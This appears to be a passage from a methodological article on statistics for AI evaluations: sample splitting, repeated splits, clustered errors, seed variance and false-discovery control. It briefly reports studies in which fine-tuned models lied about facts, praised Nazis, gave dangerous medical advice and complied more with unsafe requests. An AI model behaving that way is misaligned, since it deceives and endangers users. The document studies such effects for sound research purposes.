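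The amount of data honest forests needed to match adaptive ones depended on how much the true effects varied compared with the noise in the outcomes (the signal strength). In the tenth of datasets with the weakest signal, honest forests needed about 7% less data. As the signal grew stronger, they needed up to 27% more.

Because of this pattern, Hou and Fernández-Loría describe honesty as a form of regularisation, which means limiting how closely a model follows its training data. A regularised model is steadier but can miss real structure. Honest forests had lower variance and higher bias at every signal strength. Hou and Fernández-Loría recommend using adaptive estimation by default and treating honesty as a setting to tune, like the minimum leaf size.

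### Does the criticism apply to an evaluation report?

The forests in this benchmark had to predict an effect for each individual. A developer deciding, prompt by prompt, whether to add an instruction has the same goal and should take the results seriously. They benefit from finding the real pattern more often, and the exaggerations partly cancel out over thousands of prompts.

An evaluator who names a subgroup in a report makes one claim, so errors in other claims can't cancel out an error in that one. Hou and Fernández-Loría accept this distinction. They say honesty may still be preferable for confidence intervals and hypothesis tests, and suggest analysts could use an honest forest for those and an adaptive one for predictions. Their benchmark also provides little evidence about the evaluator's worst case, because they left out the datasets in which the effect was the same for everyone.

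Splitting the data still causes a loss, which may exceed 27% in a report. A forest uses every case for both discovery and estimation across its many trees, but an evaluator who splits the prompts once and confirms a single claim on half of them needs twice as many prompts to get the precision that the whole set would have given. The discovery half can also miss a real subgroup, so a report based on honest estimation can't treat a search that found no subgroup as evidence that the model behaves the same everywhere.

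Splitting the data also does not protect against very small leaves. Cattaneo and colleagues examined causal trees built with three ways of choosing splits, each with and without honesty. Honesty improves their bound on the largest error only by a factor of √(log log *n*), where *n* is the number of cases. That factor rises from about 1.4 at a thousand cases to 1.6 at a million. The benchmark above would not reveal the problem because it averages squared errors over all cases.

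A fixed minimum leaf size, such as 25 cases, reduces the noise but doesn't solve the theoretical problem, because the minimum would have to grow with the amount of data. Proofs that forests work well often depend instead on every split leaving at least a fixed share of the cases on each side. An evaluator can impose the same rule, or search only yes/no descriptors that are true of about half the prompts, since each allows only one split, roughly in half.

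### Two analysts, two splits

Suppose two analysts receive the same 200 prompts and answers, in which prompts with dates fail 16 points more often. Neither searches for subgroups, and each tests only the date claim on a random 100 prompts. Their estimates will vary around 16 points with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, only because they drew different halves. An estimate is significant if it exceeds 19.2 points, which happens in about 32% of splits. One analyst may therefore report a significant gap and the other no clear gap, although they received the same data and made no mistakes.

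The search makes this worse. The gaps in the two halves average about 16 points, so if dates stand out in the discovery sample with a gap of 23 points, the gap in the confirmation sample is only about 9 points. If dates don't stand out in the discovery sample, the analyst pursues some other descriptor.

Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, found the same instability in published economics. One of their examples uses data on 48 characteristics of 390 election candidates in Sierra Leone. The analysis used the lasso, a regression method, to keep only the characteristics that help predict a candidate's support among party officials, and it randomly divided the data to decide how many to keep. Across random divisions, the lasso kept 14 characteristics more than 20% of the time and kept none more than 20% of the time.

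This also lets an analyst cheat, or fool themselves. In the date example, an analyst who tries five random splits has roughly an 85% chance of getting at least one significant result. The simplest protection is to choose the split before seeing any results and keep it. The analyst then can't pick a convenient split, but the result still depends on which random split they drew.

### Repeating the split and taking medians

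Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, propose splitting the data many times and reporting the median result. They also use machine learning only to roughly predict each case's effect, and then ask simpler questions about how good that prediction is. They do this because getting the effect right for every kind of case requires assumptions that nobody can check.

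For a single split, the analyst uses the discovery sample to train any learning method to predict the treatment effect from a case's features *Z*. The prediction *S*(*Z*) is called a proxy, and it may be biased or even useless. On the confirmation sample, the analyst estimates three summaries of the true effect *s*₀(*Z*).

The best linear predictor corrects the proxy by shifting and rescaling it:

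β₁ + β₂(*S*(*Z*) − E[*S*(*Z*)]), with β₁ = E[*s*₀(*Z*)] and β₂ = Cov(*s*₀(*Z*), *S*(*Z*))/Var(*S*(*Z*)).

Here β₁ is the average effect, and β₂ measures how much of the predicted variation is real. If β₂ is 1, the proxy needs no rescaling. β₂ is 0 if the effect is the same for every prompt or the proxy is unrelated to it. Suppose the proxy predicts that an instruction cuts failures by 20 points on half the prompts and by 4 points on the other half, while the true cuts are 14 and 10. The predicted difference is 16 points and the true difference is 4, so β₂ is 4/16 = 0.25.

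Nobody observes *s*₀(*Z*) for a single case, but a regression on the confirmation sample can still recover both numbers. When every case has the same probability *p* of treatment, the regression is

*Yᵢ* = baseline terms + β₁(*Dᵢ* − *p*) + β₂(*Dᵢ* − *p*)(*Sᵢ* − *S̄*) + *εᵢ*,

where *Yᵢ* is the outcome, *Dᵢ* is 1 for treated cases and 0 for controls, and *S̄* is the average proxy. The baseline terms include a prediction of the outcome without treatment, which reduces noise.

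The sorted group effects answer a more concrete question. The analyst ranks the confirmation cases by their proxy, divides them into *K* groups, usually fifths, and estimates the average effect in each group *G_k*:

γ_k = E[*s*₀(*Z*) | *G_k*].

If the proxy has found real differences, the top and bottom groups should differ, and γ_K − γ₁ measures by how much.

The last summary, which they call classification analysis, compares the average characteristics of the most and least affected groups. For a characteristic *g*, such as prompt length, it estimates

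δ_K − δ₁ = E[*g* | *G_K*] − E[*g* | *G*₁].

This comparison can show that the prompts on which the instruction helps most are shorter, though not that shortness is the reason.

The analyst repeats all of this for many random splits of the data, 250 in their application, and reports the median of each estimate. The reported interval runs from the median of the lower limits to the median of the upper limits. For p-values, the analyst takes the median of the one-sided p-values in each direction and doubles the smaller median to get a two-sided p-value.

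The median of valid p-values from many divisions can have up to twice the nominal error rate. When the null hypothesis is true, each division gives p < 0.05 with probability 5%, so on average across datasets, 5% of divisions do. The median falls below 0.05 only in datasets where at least half the divisions give p < 0.05. At most 10% of datasets can be like this, or the average would exceed 5%. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, the analyst has to require a median p-value below 0.025. Similarly, medians of 97.5% intervals guarantee 95% coverage in large samples, provided the true quantity changes little from one division to the next.

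Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the correction is unnecessary if the medians vary less than the results of single splits. They consider this condition plausible but can't establish it in general. They advise against correcting because their simulations gave a false positive rate below the nominal rate. An evaluator who wants a guarantee should still use the stricter level.

### Immunisation in India

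They applied the method to an experiment in the Indian state of Haryana, where many children start a course of vaccinations but don't finish it. The programme combined small rewards that grew with each visit, text-message reminders, and local "ambassadors" who spread news of immunisation camps. It was effective but expensive, and the government wanted to know where to use it. The researchers' plan, written in advance, listed broad kinds of village characteristics to examine but didn't single any out.

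The analysis compared 25 villages that had the full programme with 78 that did not, over 12 months, using 36 village characteristics. In an average month, about 10.1 children per village received the measles vaccine with the programme and 7.3 without it. Of the four learning methods they tried, the best was the elastic net, a regression that shrinks the influence of weak predictors. Its medians over 250 divisions were:

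| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, β₁ (children per month) | +2.8 | 1.1 to 4.5 |
| Share of predicted variation that is real, β₂ | 1.05 | 0.83 to 1.26 |
| Effect in the most affected fifth | +13.2 | 8.2 to 18.7 |
| Effect in the least affected fifth | −8.0 | −13.4 to −2.6 |
| Difference between those fifths | 21.6 | 13.7 to 29.7 |

The most affected villages had lower vaccination rates to begin with. About 13% of older children there had received the measles vaccine by 15 months of age, compared with 24% in the least affected villages. Nobody could have been sure beforehand that villages with low rates would respond most, since parents there might have distrusted vaccines and ignored the programme. In the least affected villages, the programme seems to have discouraged vaccination. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest that small rewards may have displaced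 parents' own reasons for vaccinating.

That negative effect deserves caution, because only 25 villages had the programme and each confirmation sample contained a third of the data. If the divisions kept each village whole, a confirmation sample had about eight treated villages, and each fifth of that sample had one or two. Repeating the division 250 times makes the result depend less on how the villages were divided, but it adds no villages. There is stronger evidence that the effect varied and was larger where vaccination had been low than there is for the exact size of the harm, because a neural network gave similar results and the pattern was similar across several measures of earlier vaccination.

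### Do analysts need hundreds of splits?

Imai and Li (2025), in *Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized experiments"*, object to the computing cost. They propose to divide the data once into *L* equal parts, called folds. Each fold serves in turn as the confirmation sample for a model trained on the others, and the analyst averages the *L* estimates. This is cross-fitting, and its difficulty is that the estimates aren't independent, because the training samples overlap and each fold also trains models for the others. Imai and Li handle this with a formula for the variance of the average:

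Var(γ̂_k) = Var(γ̂_k from one fold) − ((*L* − 1)/*L*) × E[*V_k*²],

where *V_k*² is the variance of the estimates between folds. The subtracted term is the precision gained by using every fold.

In Imai and Li's simulations, repeated splitting took about 40 times as much computing. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect nearly 100% of the time, so they were safe but wider than necessary. They were generally wider than Imai and Li's intervals, but the two were roughly equal in large samples when repeated splitting also used a model of the baseline outcome.

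For most evaluators, repeating the split 250 times usually adds little computing, because they only refit a small statistical model to the table of results and don't run the language model on thousands of prompts again. Repetition is impractical when a person finds the subgroups by reading transcripts, since the reader can't forget the first half before reading the second.

Wager (2024), in *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity*, is more concerned with lost power. He considers a test of whether the effect varies at all in the way a model predicts. With *K* folds, the analyst trains on fold 1 and tests on fold 2, then trains on folds 1 and 2 and tests on fold 3, and so on. Each test gives a statistic *T_k* that behaves like a standard normal draw if there is nothing to find, and the analyst combines them:

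*z* = (*T*₂ + *T*₃ + … + *T_K*)/√(*K* − 1).

The sequential method trains each model only on earlier folds, so those folds can't bias the next statistic when the null hypothesis is true. Ordinary cross-fitting doesn't guarantee this. In Wager's simulation, with 1,000 cases and five folds, treating the cross-fitted statistics as independent gave 9.7% false positives at a nominal 5%, compared with 5.2% for the sequential method. When the effect did vary, the sequential method detected the variation 66% of the time, compared with 21% for the median p-value over the five folds.

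The sequential method does better because it combines weak results that agree. If all four statistics are 1.2, each has a p-value of 0.23, and so does their median. The sequential method gives *z* = 4.8/2 = 2.4, with a p-value of 0.016.

The comparison is a little unfair, since Chernozhukov and colleagues don't take the median over five small folds. They confirm on a third of the data and repeat the division. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to: Comments on "Fisher-Schultz Lecture"*, reran Wager's simulation with three folds, and with 100 divisions as well as one:

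| Method | False positives, one division | Power, one division | False positives, 100 divisions | Power, 100 divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search two thirds, confirm on one third | 5.1% | 45% | 0.00% | 41% |
| Sequential | 4.7% | 63% | 0.03% | 65% |
| Cross-fitting, treated as independent | 8.4% | 81% | 0.8% | 84% |

Repeating the reply's own two-part method 100 times slightly reduced its power and eliminated its false positives, which is stricter than a 5% test needs to be. A single sequential test found real variation more often than those 100 repetitions did, which supports Wager's criticism. Cross-fitting with repetition performed best, but the reply warns against relying on this result, because a learner can easily detect that an effect is zero everywhere and cross-fitting may do worse on harder questions.

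The reply's stronger answer to Imai and Li concerns analysts who try several random seeds, the numbers that determine how the data are divided. In a simulation with no real effect and outcome noise with a standard deviation of 1, an analyst who tried five seeds and kept the largest result overstated the difference between two groups by 0.14 with Imai and Li's method and by 0.03 with medians over 100 divisions. This distorted the estimates rather than the tests, since neither method's false positive rate exceeded 2%.

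An analyst still has to decide how many divisions are enough. Ritzwoller and Romano suggest choosing a tolerance, such as 2 percentage points, and an error rate, such as 5%. The program keeps adding divisions and averaging the results until two independent runs would differ by more than 2 points only about 5% of the time. If single divisions give estimates with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, this takes about 90 divisions. Lowering the tolerance to 1 point raises the number to about 370.

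### Finding subgroups that stay the same

We can take a median across divisions for a quantity that exists in every division, such as the effect in the most affected fifth, but not for the names of subgroups. If one division produces "long prompts with a deadline" and another produces "prompts with more than five tools", there is no median between them. The most affected fifth isn't a named subgroup, because its members depend on a model that may be too complicated to describe and that changes with each division.

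*Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (Huang, Tang and Kenney, 2025) presents causal distillation trees, a method that aims to find short, readable subgroups that change less from one split to another. It again starts by setting aside a confirmation sample. A flexible model, the teacher, predicts the effect for each remaining case without having been trained on that case. An ordinary decision tree, the student, then learns to reproduce these predictions from the cases' features, and its leaves become the subgroups. The effect in each leaf is estimated from the confirmation sample, as in any honest tree.

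The student is more stable than a causal tree because it learns from the teacher's predictions, which smooth out much of the noise. A causal tree estimates differences in effect from raw outcomes, such as whether the model misbehaved in a scenario. Errors in the teacher's predictions can still put the student's splits in the wrong place, so the method requires that the best place to split the predictions is also the best place to split the true effects.

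Huang and colleagues choose between teachers by measuring how similar the subgroups remain when the analysis is repeated. They call their measure the Jaccard Subgroup Similarity Index. A Jaccard index divides the number of cases that two groups share by the number in at least one of them. If one run's subgroup has 200 scenarios, another's has 250, and 150 are in both, the index is 150/300 = 0.5. In a trial of HIV treatments, Huang and colleagues report that their method found more stable subgroups than competing methods did.

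Stability is a good reason to prefer one description of a pattern over another, but it is weak evidence that the pattern is real, because chance patterns can be stable too. If prompts with dates happen to fail 16 points more often across all 200 prompts, random halves of the 200 will also show a gap of about 16 points on average, and dates will keep appearing near the top of the search. Huang and colleagues prove that the method finds the right subgroups, but their proof assumes that a single best split exists, which excludes the case where the effect is the same for everyone.

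If an evaluator splits the full dataset hundreds of times and then reports the subgroup that came up most often, they have used every prompt to choose it, which brings back part of the winner's curse. They can avoid this by repeating the splits only within the discovery sample and settling on one subgroup description before opening the confirmation sample.

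## What has to be kept apart: answers, prompts or training runs?

The examples so far had one model and one answer per prompt, so the evaluator could only divide the data by prompt. Real evaluations often collect many answers to each prompt, build many prompts from one template, or compare several trained models. A confirmation sample protects only against chance errors that differ between the two halves of the data, so the evaluator has to divide the data at the level to which the claim generalises. The evaluator needs new prompts to confirm a claim about prompts in general, and newly trained models to confirm a claim about a way of training models.

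### When both halves contain the same prompts

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts 10 times each and fails 40% of the time. Some prompts are harder for it than others, and these differences account for half of the variance in the scores. The evaluator again has 40 descriptors, each true of half the prompts and none related to failure among prompts in general.

The 50 prompts that contain a date will still, by chance, be somewhat harder or easier than the other 50. With these numbers, the standard deviation of that difference is 6.9 points. Collecting more answers to the same prompts will not remove the difference, because the model really does fail more often on one set of prompts than on the other.

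Now the evaluator divides the 1,000 answers at random, so each half gets about five answers to every prompt. The largest gap in the discovery half is typically about 18 points. The same descriptor then shows a gap of about 15 points in the confirmation half, because that half contains the same hard prompts. The ordinary formula for 500 answers gives a standard error of only 4.4 points, so in about 92% of such searches the evaluator seems to confirm a pattern that does not exist. With 100 answers per prompt, this happens practically every time, because the extra answers measure the quirks of the same 100 prompts more precisely.

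The remedy is to divide the prompts and keep all the answers to each prompt together. The confirmation gap then centres on zero. The same is true when a language model does the searching.

### A fixed list of prompts, or all prompts like them

Dividing the answers does confirm that the model fails more often on these particular 50 prompts than on the other 50. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name the two possible targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a fixed test, and generalised accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

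The failure rate on these 100 prompts and the failure rate on all prompts like them can have the same estimate but very different error bars. For the model above, the standard error is about 1.1 points for these 100 prompts, because only the sampling of answers is uncertain. It is 3.6 points for all prompts like them, because another 100 prompts might have been harder or easier. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

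A developer who checks every new version of a product against the same list of known failures may care only about that list. But an evaluator who writes that a model fails more often "when a prompt contains a date" is making a claim about untested prompts, so needs the wider error bars.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models for estimating generalised accuracy. Such a model treats each question's difficulty as a random draw. In the simplest version for a subgroup claim, *pᵢ* is the probability that the language model fails prompt *i*, and

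log(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)) = α + β*Dᵢ* + *bᵢ*,

where *Dᵢ* is 1 if the prompt contains a date and 0 otherwise, β is the gap between the two groups on the log-odds scale, and *bᵢ* is whatever else makes that prompt hard or easy. The analyst usually assumes that the *bᵢ* follow a normal distribution, and estimates its variance along with α and β. The uncertainty in β then reflects how much prompts differ.

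Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on results from 22 models on three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals. The added precision depends on extra assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, which the analyst can partly check against the data.

A mixed model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency within one question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with questions about small tables of data and the other with questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their scores varied more from one table question to the next. Repeating a table question therefore adds less information than repeating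 a logic question.

### How much repeated answers are worth

Miller handles the problem without a mixed model, using clustered standard errors. A cluster is a group of observations that resemble each other, such as the answers to one prompt or the questions about one passage of text. Let *s_{i,c}* be the score of observation *i* in cluster *c*, *s̄* the overall average and *n* the total number of observations. The clustered standard error is

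√( SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (*s_{i,c}* − *s̄*)(*s_{j,c}* − *s̄*) ),

where SE is the ordinary standard error. Each product in the sum compares two members of the same cluster. If both tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If members of a cluster are no more alike than any other observations, the products cancel out and the ordinary formula is right.

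Miller computed both kinds of standard error for three published evaluations, using models from Anthropic, where he works. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio gives the number of independent questions that would have been equally informative:

| Evaluation | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
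| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

When all clusters are the same size, the formula becomes simpler. Suppose each cluster has *m* members, each score has variance σ², and any two members of a cluster have correlation ρ. Each of the *n* scores shares a cluster with *m* − 1 others, and each of those pairings contributes a covariance of ρσ². The variance of the average is therefore

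(*n*σ² + *n*(*m* − 1)ρσ²)/*n*² = (σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. For repeated answers, ρ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between prompts. In the example with 100 prompts, *m* is 10 and ρ is 0.5, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 answers carry as much information about prompts in general as about 182 answers (1,000/5.5), each to a different prompt. The standard error of the failure rate is 3.6 percentage points, while the ordinary formula gives 1.5.

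However many answers an evaluator collects to the same 100 prompts, the equivalent number of independent answers never exceeds 100/ρ = 200. An evaluator who can collect 1,000 answers and write more prompts learns far more from one answer to each of 1,000 prompts than from ten answers to each of 100.

Clustered errors and splitting by prompt correct different mistakes. The split stops the search from biasing the confirmation estimate, and the clustered error makes the interval wide enough. In the same example, the chance of a significant result for the best-looking of 40 meaningless descriptors is roughly:

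| What the evaluator divides | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 92% | 53% |
| Whole prompts | 40% | 5% |

When every prompt has the same number of answers, an evaluator can skip the formula by averaging the answers to each prompt and treating each average as one observation. With more complicated data, the evaluator can use a bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the data. The software library *evalci* has a version that draws whole clusters.

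### Paraphrases, translations and templates

Different prompts can also form a cluster. Ten paraphrases of one request probably present the model with the same difficulty. If the evaluator puts some in each half, the confirmation sample will contain near-copies of prompts in the discovery sample.

MGSM gives a rough idea of how strong this effect can be. Its 2,500 questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages, and its ratio of 1.88 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28. Paraphrases in a single language may resemble each other even more than translations do, though these figures don't show whether they do.

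Templates cause the same problem. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 templates, such as a request to book a meeting, and fills each with ten combinations of names and places. If five of the long templates happen to be hard for the model, it will do badly on many of their 50 prompts, and length will look like the cause. A random half of the 200 prompts will show the same pattern, because both halves will include prompts from those five templates. The evaluator has only 20 observations about length, one per template, and should put all the prompts from ten templates in each half.

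When a language model writes the prompts, it is easy to lose track of which ones are related. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) built a test of misaligned behaviour for *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* by writing seed prompts by hand, having a language model generate variations, and keeping 240 of the results. Anyone who searches such a test for subgroups and then tries to confirm them should keep all the variations of one seed together, which requires recording the seed each prompt came from.

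Clustering can change a conclusion even when nobody has searched for a pattern. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether an edit to a model affected broad misalignment more than a comparison behaviour. He had decided in advance to call the difference negligible if its 95% interval lay within 0.4 standard deviations of zero. Across 195 test items, the interval ran from −0.33 to +0.14. But the items used only 75 distinct prompts. If additional items on the same prompt added no information, the interval would widen to about −0.48 to +0.28, which extends past the −0.4 limit. Nadaf therefore withdrew the claim that the difference was negligible and claimed only that he had not detected one.

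### Comparisons within a prompt

Some comparisons benefit from clustering. When the evaluator runs every prompt both with and without an added instruction, the prompt's difficulty cancels out. Suppose there are *n* prompts with *K* answers in each condition. The standard error of the average effect is

√((σ_τ² + 2σ_ε²/*K*)/*n*),

where σ_τ² is the variance of the instruction's effect between prompts and σ_ε² is the variance of answers to one prompt. The variance in difficulty does not appear.

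If the effect varies between the 100 prompts in the earlier example with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each prompt gets five answers with the instruction and five without, the standard error is 2.4 points. If the evaluator instead added the instruction to 50 prompts and left it out of the other 50, with the same 1,000 answers in total, the standard error would exceed 7 points. Matching the paired design's standard error would take about nine times as many prompts.

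To test whether the instruction works better on prompts with a date, the evaluator can compare the paired effects for the 50 prompts with a date and the 50 without. The standard error of this comparison is about 4.8 points. The date is a property of the whole prompt, so the comparison has 100 observations, one per prompt. A search for such patterns still has to split the data by prompt, keeping all answers to the same prompt together.

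Sometimes the evaluator can vary the descriptor within a prompt, by writing each prompt once with a date and once without. This makes the estimate of the gap more precise, and also makes it causal, because nothing else about the prompt changes. Both versions then have to go in the same half.

### One trained model is one observation of its training

Many claims about context concern training, such as the claim that fine-tuning on some dataset makes a model misbehave in certain settings. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small dataset. The result depends partly on a random seed, a number that sets things like the order of the examples, so repeating the same fine-tuning with another seed gives a somewhat different model.

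A claim about one released model doesn't need any retraining, because that model is what people will use. A claim about the recipe does. If an evaluator trains one model with each of two recipes, the variance of the difference in their scores is

2σ²_run + (variance from prompts and answers),

where σ²_run is the variance between runs of one recipe. Extra prompts reduce only the second part. Each model is one observation of its recipe, however many questions it answers.

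Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, discovered this late. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between versions of a model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and tested all three models on the same 1,000 questions with no randomness in the answers:

| Seed | Overall score | Logic questions |
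|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 |

The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference between datasets and recipes that they had been trying to explain. If the runs with seeds 42 and 43 had used different recipes, an evaluator might have reported that the second recipe harms logic in particular. Held-out logic questions would very probably have confirmed that claim, because the second model really was worse at logic. Only the third run shows that the same recipe can produce a model without this weakness.

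*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model entered in a competition. With one seed, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples appeared to cut the error score by 0.010, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.020. The effect disappeared when the researchers retrained with three new seeds, and the average scores at four training-set sizes were all between 0.0397 and 0.0407. The interval had reflected variation from the choice of test items but not from the choice of seed.

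### Emergent misalignment across runs

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved on unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. The models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The measured rate of misalignment depended heavily on the questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, it was 20% on eight questions that Betley's group had selected afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

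To see how reliably the recipe has this effect, Schreiber and Goldstein applied it to 12 open models with two seeds each. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, scored both from 0 to 10 for alignment, and subtracted the insecure copy's average from the secure copy's. Five models had a significant difference on at least one seed:

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
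|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

An evaluator would have found the effect in two models after training only the first version of each, and in five after training only the second. Schreiber and Goldstein call the result consistent in two models and inconsistent in three.

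"Inconsistent" is too strong, however, because a difference can be significant in one run and not in another without the runs themselves differing. For Llama-3.1-70B, the non-significant difference of 0.99 implies a standard error of at least 0.5. If the other run's standard error was similar, the gap of 1.07 between the runs gives a *z* of at most about 1.5. The seeds may have mattered, or the tests may have lacked the power to detect a moderate effect in both runs.

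Schreiber and Goldstein also report that larger models become more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the effect. They collected over a million answers, but this claim rests on only 13 models, the 12 open ones and GPT-4o, whose size is an estimate. These amount to fewer than 13 independent models, since several come from the same family and one is the base version of another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tested eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets, found no clear relationship with size. Neither study tested enough models to settle the question.

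Large effects persist across retraining. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and gave them 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning substantially increased harmful compliance in every combination, but the size of the increase was less certain. The widest range among many settings was from 73% to 82% compliance depending on the seed, and some of that difference came from randomness in sampling the answers.

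How much runs vary also depends on what the evaluator measures. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek models differed in accuracy, but all three reasoned almost entirely in Greek, which the original model never did. A change that large can be established without dozens of runs.

### How many runs are enough?

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the usual formula for the number of runs per recipe,

*n* ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ_run/Δ)²,

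where Δ is the difference to detect with 90% power at the 5% level. Their three runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Detecting a difference of 6.3 points, their largest, would take about 11 runs of each recipe, and 3.2 points would take about 40. They could not afford either. Three runs also say little about σ_run itself: if scores vary normally between runs, the 95% interval for it extends from about 2 to 28 points.

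Many researchers can't afford even a second training run. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* covers 104 combinations of model and dataset with one run each, and states that its error bars leave out variation between runs. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for making models safer, drew five sets of answers from each of two trained models. The paper acknowledges that this does not replace retraining, since it measures only the randomness in the answers.

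Nadaf's compromise needs fewer training runs: he trained some conditions several times and the others once. He pooled the variance between runs from the repeated conditions and added it to the error bars of the rest. This assumes that every condition varies equally between runs. One of the three Greek models collapsed, which is a reason to doubt that assumption, because a recipe that occasionally fails badly may vary much more than one that doesn't.

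The right unit can also differ between two claims in one study. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations in varying proportions. On some individual questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. Because that claim is about individual questions, more training runs would support it but more questions would not. The researchers trained six models instead of three at the three most important proportions, and the intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. The lack of overlap is good evidence if the intervals account for variation between runs as well as between answers. If the first three runs suggested the pattern, only the added runs are a fair test of it.

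An evaluator claiming that a recipe causes misbehaviour on a certain kind of prompt has to generalise over both runs and prompts. With six runs and 200 prompts, they can search three runs on 100 prompts, then confirm on the other three runs with the other 100 prompts. This leaves half of the results unused, because each of those answers shares either a run or a prompt with the search and still carries its quirks.

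## Which of many candidate patterns should a report confirm?

The splits described so far make the test of any one pattern fair. But a search usually turns up several candidate patterns, and if the evaluator tests them all on the same confirmation sample, the chance of a false finding rises with the number of tests. If 10 irrelevant descriptors reach confirmation and the evaluator tests each at p < 0.05, the chance of at least one false finding is 40%, the same as in a search of 10 descriptors without a split.

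### Which error to limit

An evaluator can limit the familywise error rate, which is the probability of reporting at least one false finding. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 10 candidates and a significance level of 0.05, each candidate needs a p-value below 0.005. *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026) shows the effect in simulations that test whether a model fits the data in each of two to six regions. Without a correction, the chance of at least one false alarm rose from 8.7% with two regions to 24.2% with six. With Bonferroni, it stayed between 3.8% and 6.0% for regions of equal size.

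The alternative is to limit the false discovery rate. If *R* is the number of reported findings and *V* is the number of those that are false, *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) defines this rate as

FDR = E[*V*/max(*R*, 1)].

False discovery rate (FDR) control is a looser standard than familywise control, so it misses fewer real patterns. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026), a tutorial for clinical trials, recommends familywise control for claims meant to be final and FDR control for exploring many candidates. The same division suits evaluation reports, because a reader will treat a single weakness named in a summary as established, while a developer investigating 30 leads can tolerate three false ones.

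Splitting the data makes either correction less strict. The evaluator who searched 40 descriptors and took 10 forward has to correct for only 10 confirmation tests, because the other 30 descriptors were never tested on the confirmation sample.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The standard way to control the FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, or BH. The evaluator chooses a limit *q*, sorts the *L* p-values from smallest to largest, and compares the p-value at rank *r* with *qr*/*L*. BH finds the largest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and selects that candidate and every candidate ranked above it. Take 10 candidates:

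| Rank | p-value | Limit for *q* = 0.05 | Limit for *q* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.06 |
| 7 to 10 | above 0.2 | 0.035 to 0.05 | 0.07 to 0.10 |

With *q* = 0.05, BH selects three candidates, while Bonferroni at the 5% level selects two. With *q* = 0.10, BH selects five. It includes the fourth, even though that candidate's p-value exceeds its limit, because the fifth candidate's p-value is within its limit.

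The reasoning behind the procedure is simple. When a descriptor doesn't matter, its p-value falls below *t* with probability *t*. Among *L* candidates, at most *L* × *t* false ones should therefore fall below *t* on average. Dividing by the number that actually do gives an estimate of the false share:

estimated false share = *L* × *t* / (number of p-values at or below *t*).

At *t* = 0.048 the estimate is 0.48/5, or 9.6%, just under the 10% limit. BH uses the largest *t* that keeps the estimate within *q*. The guarantee holds if the p-values are independent, or positively dependent in a certain technical sense.

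### Permutation p-values

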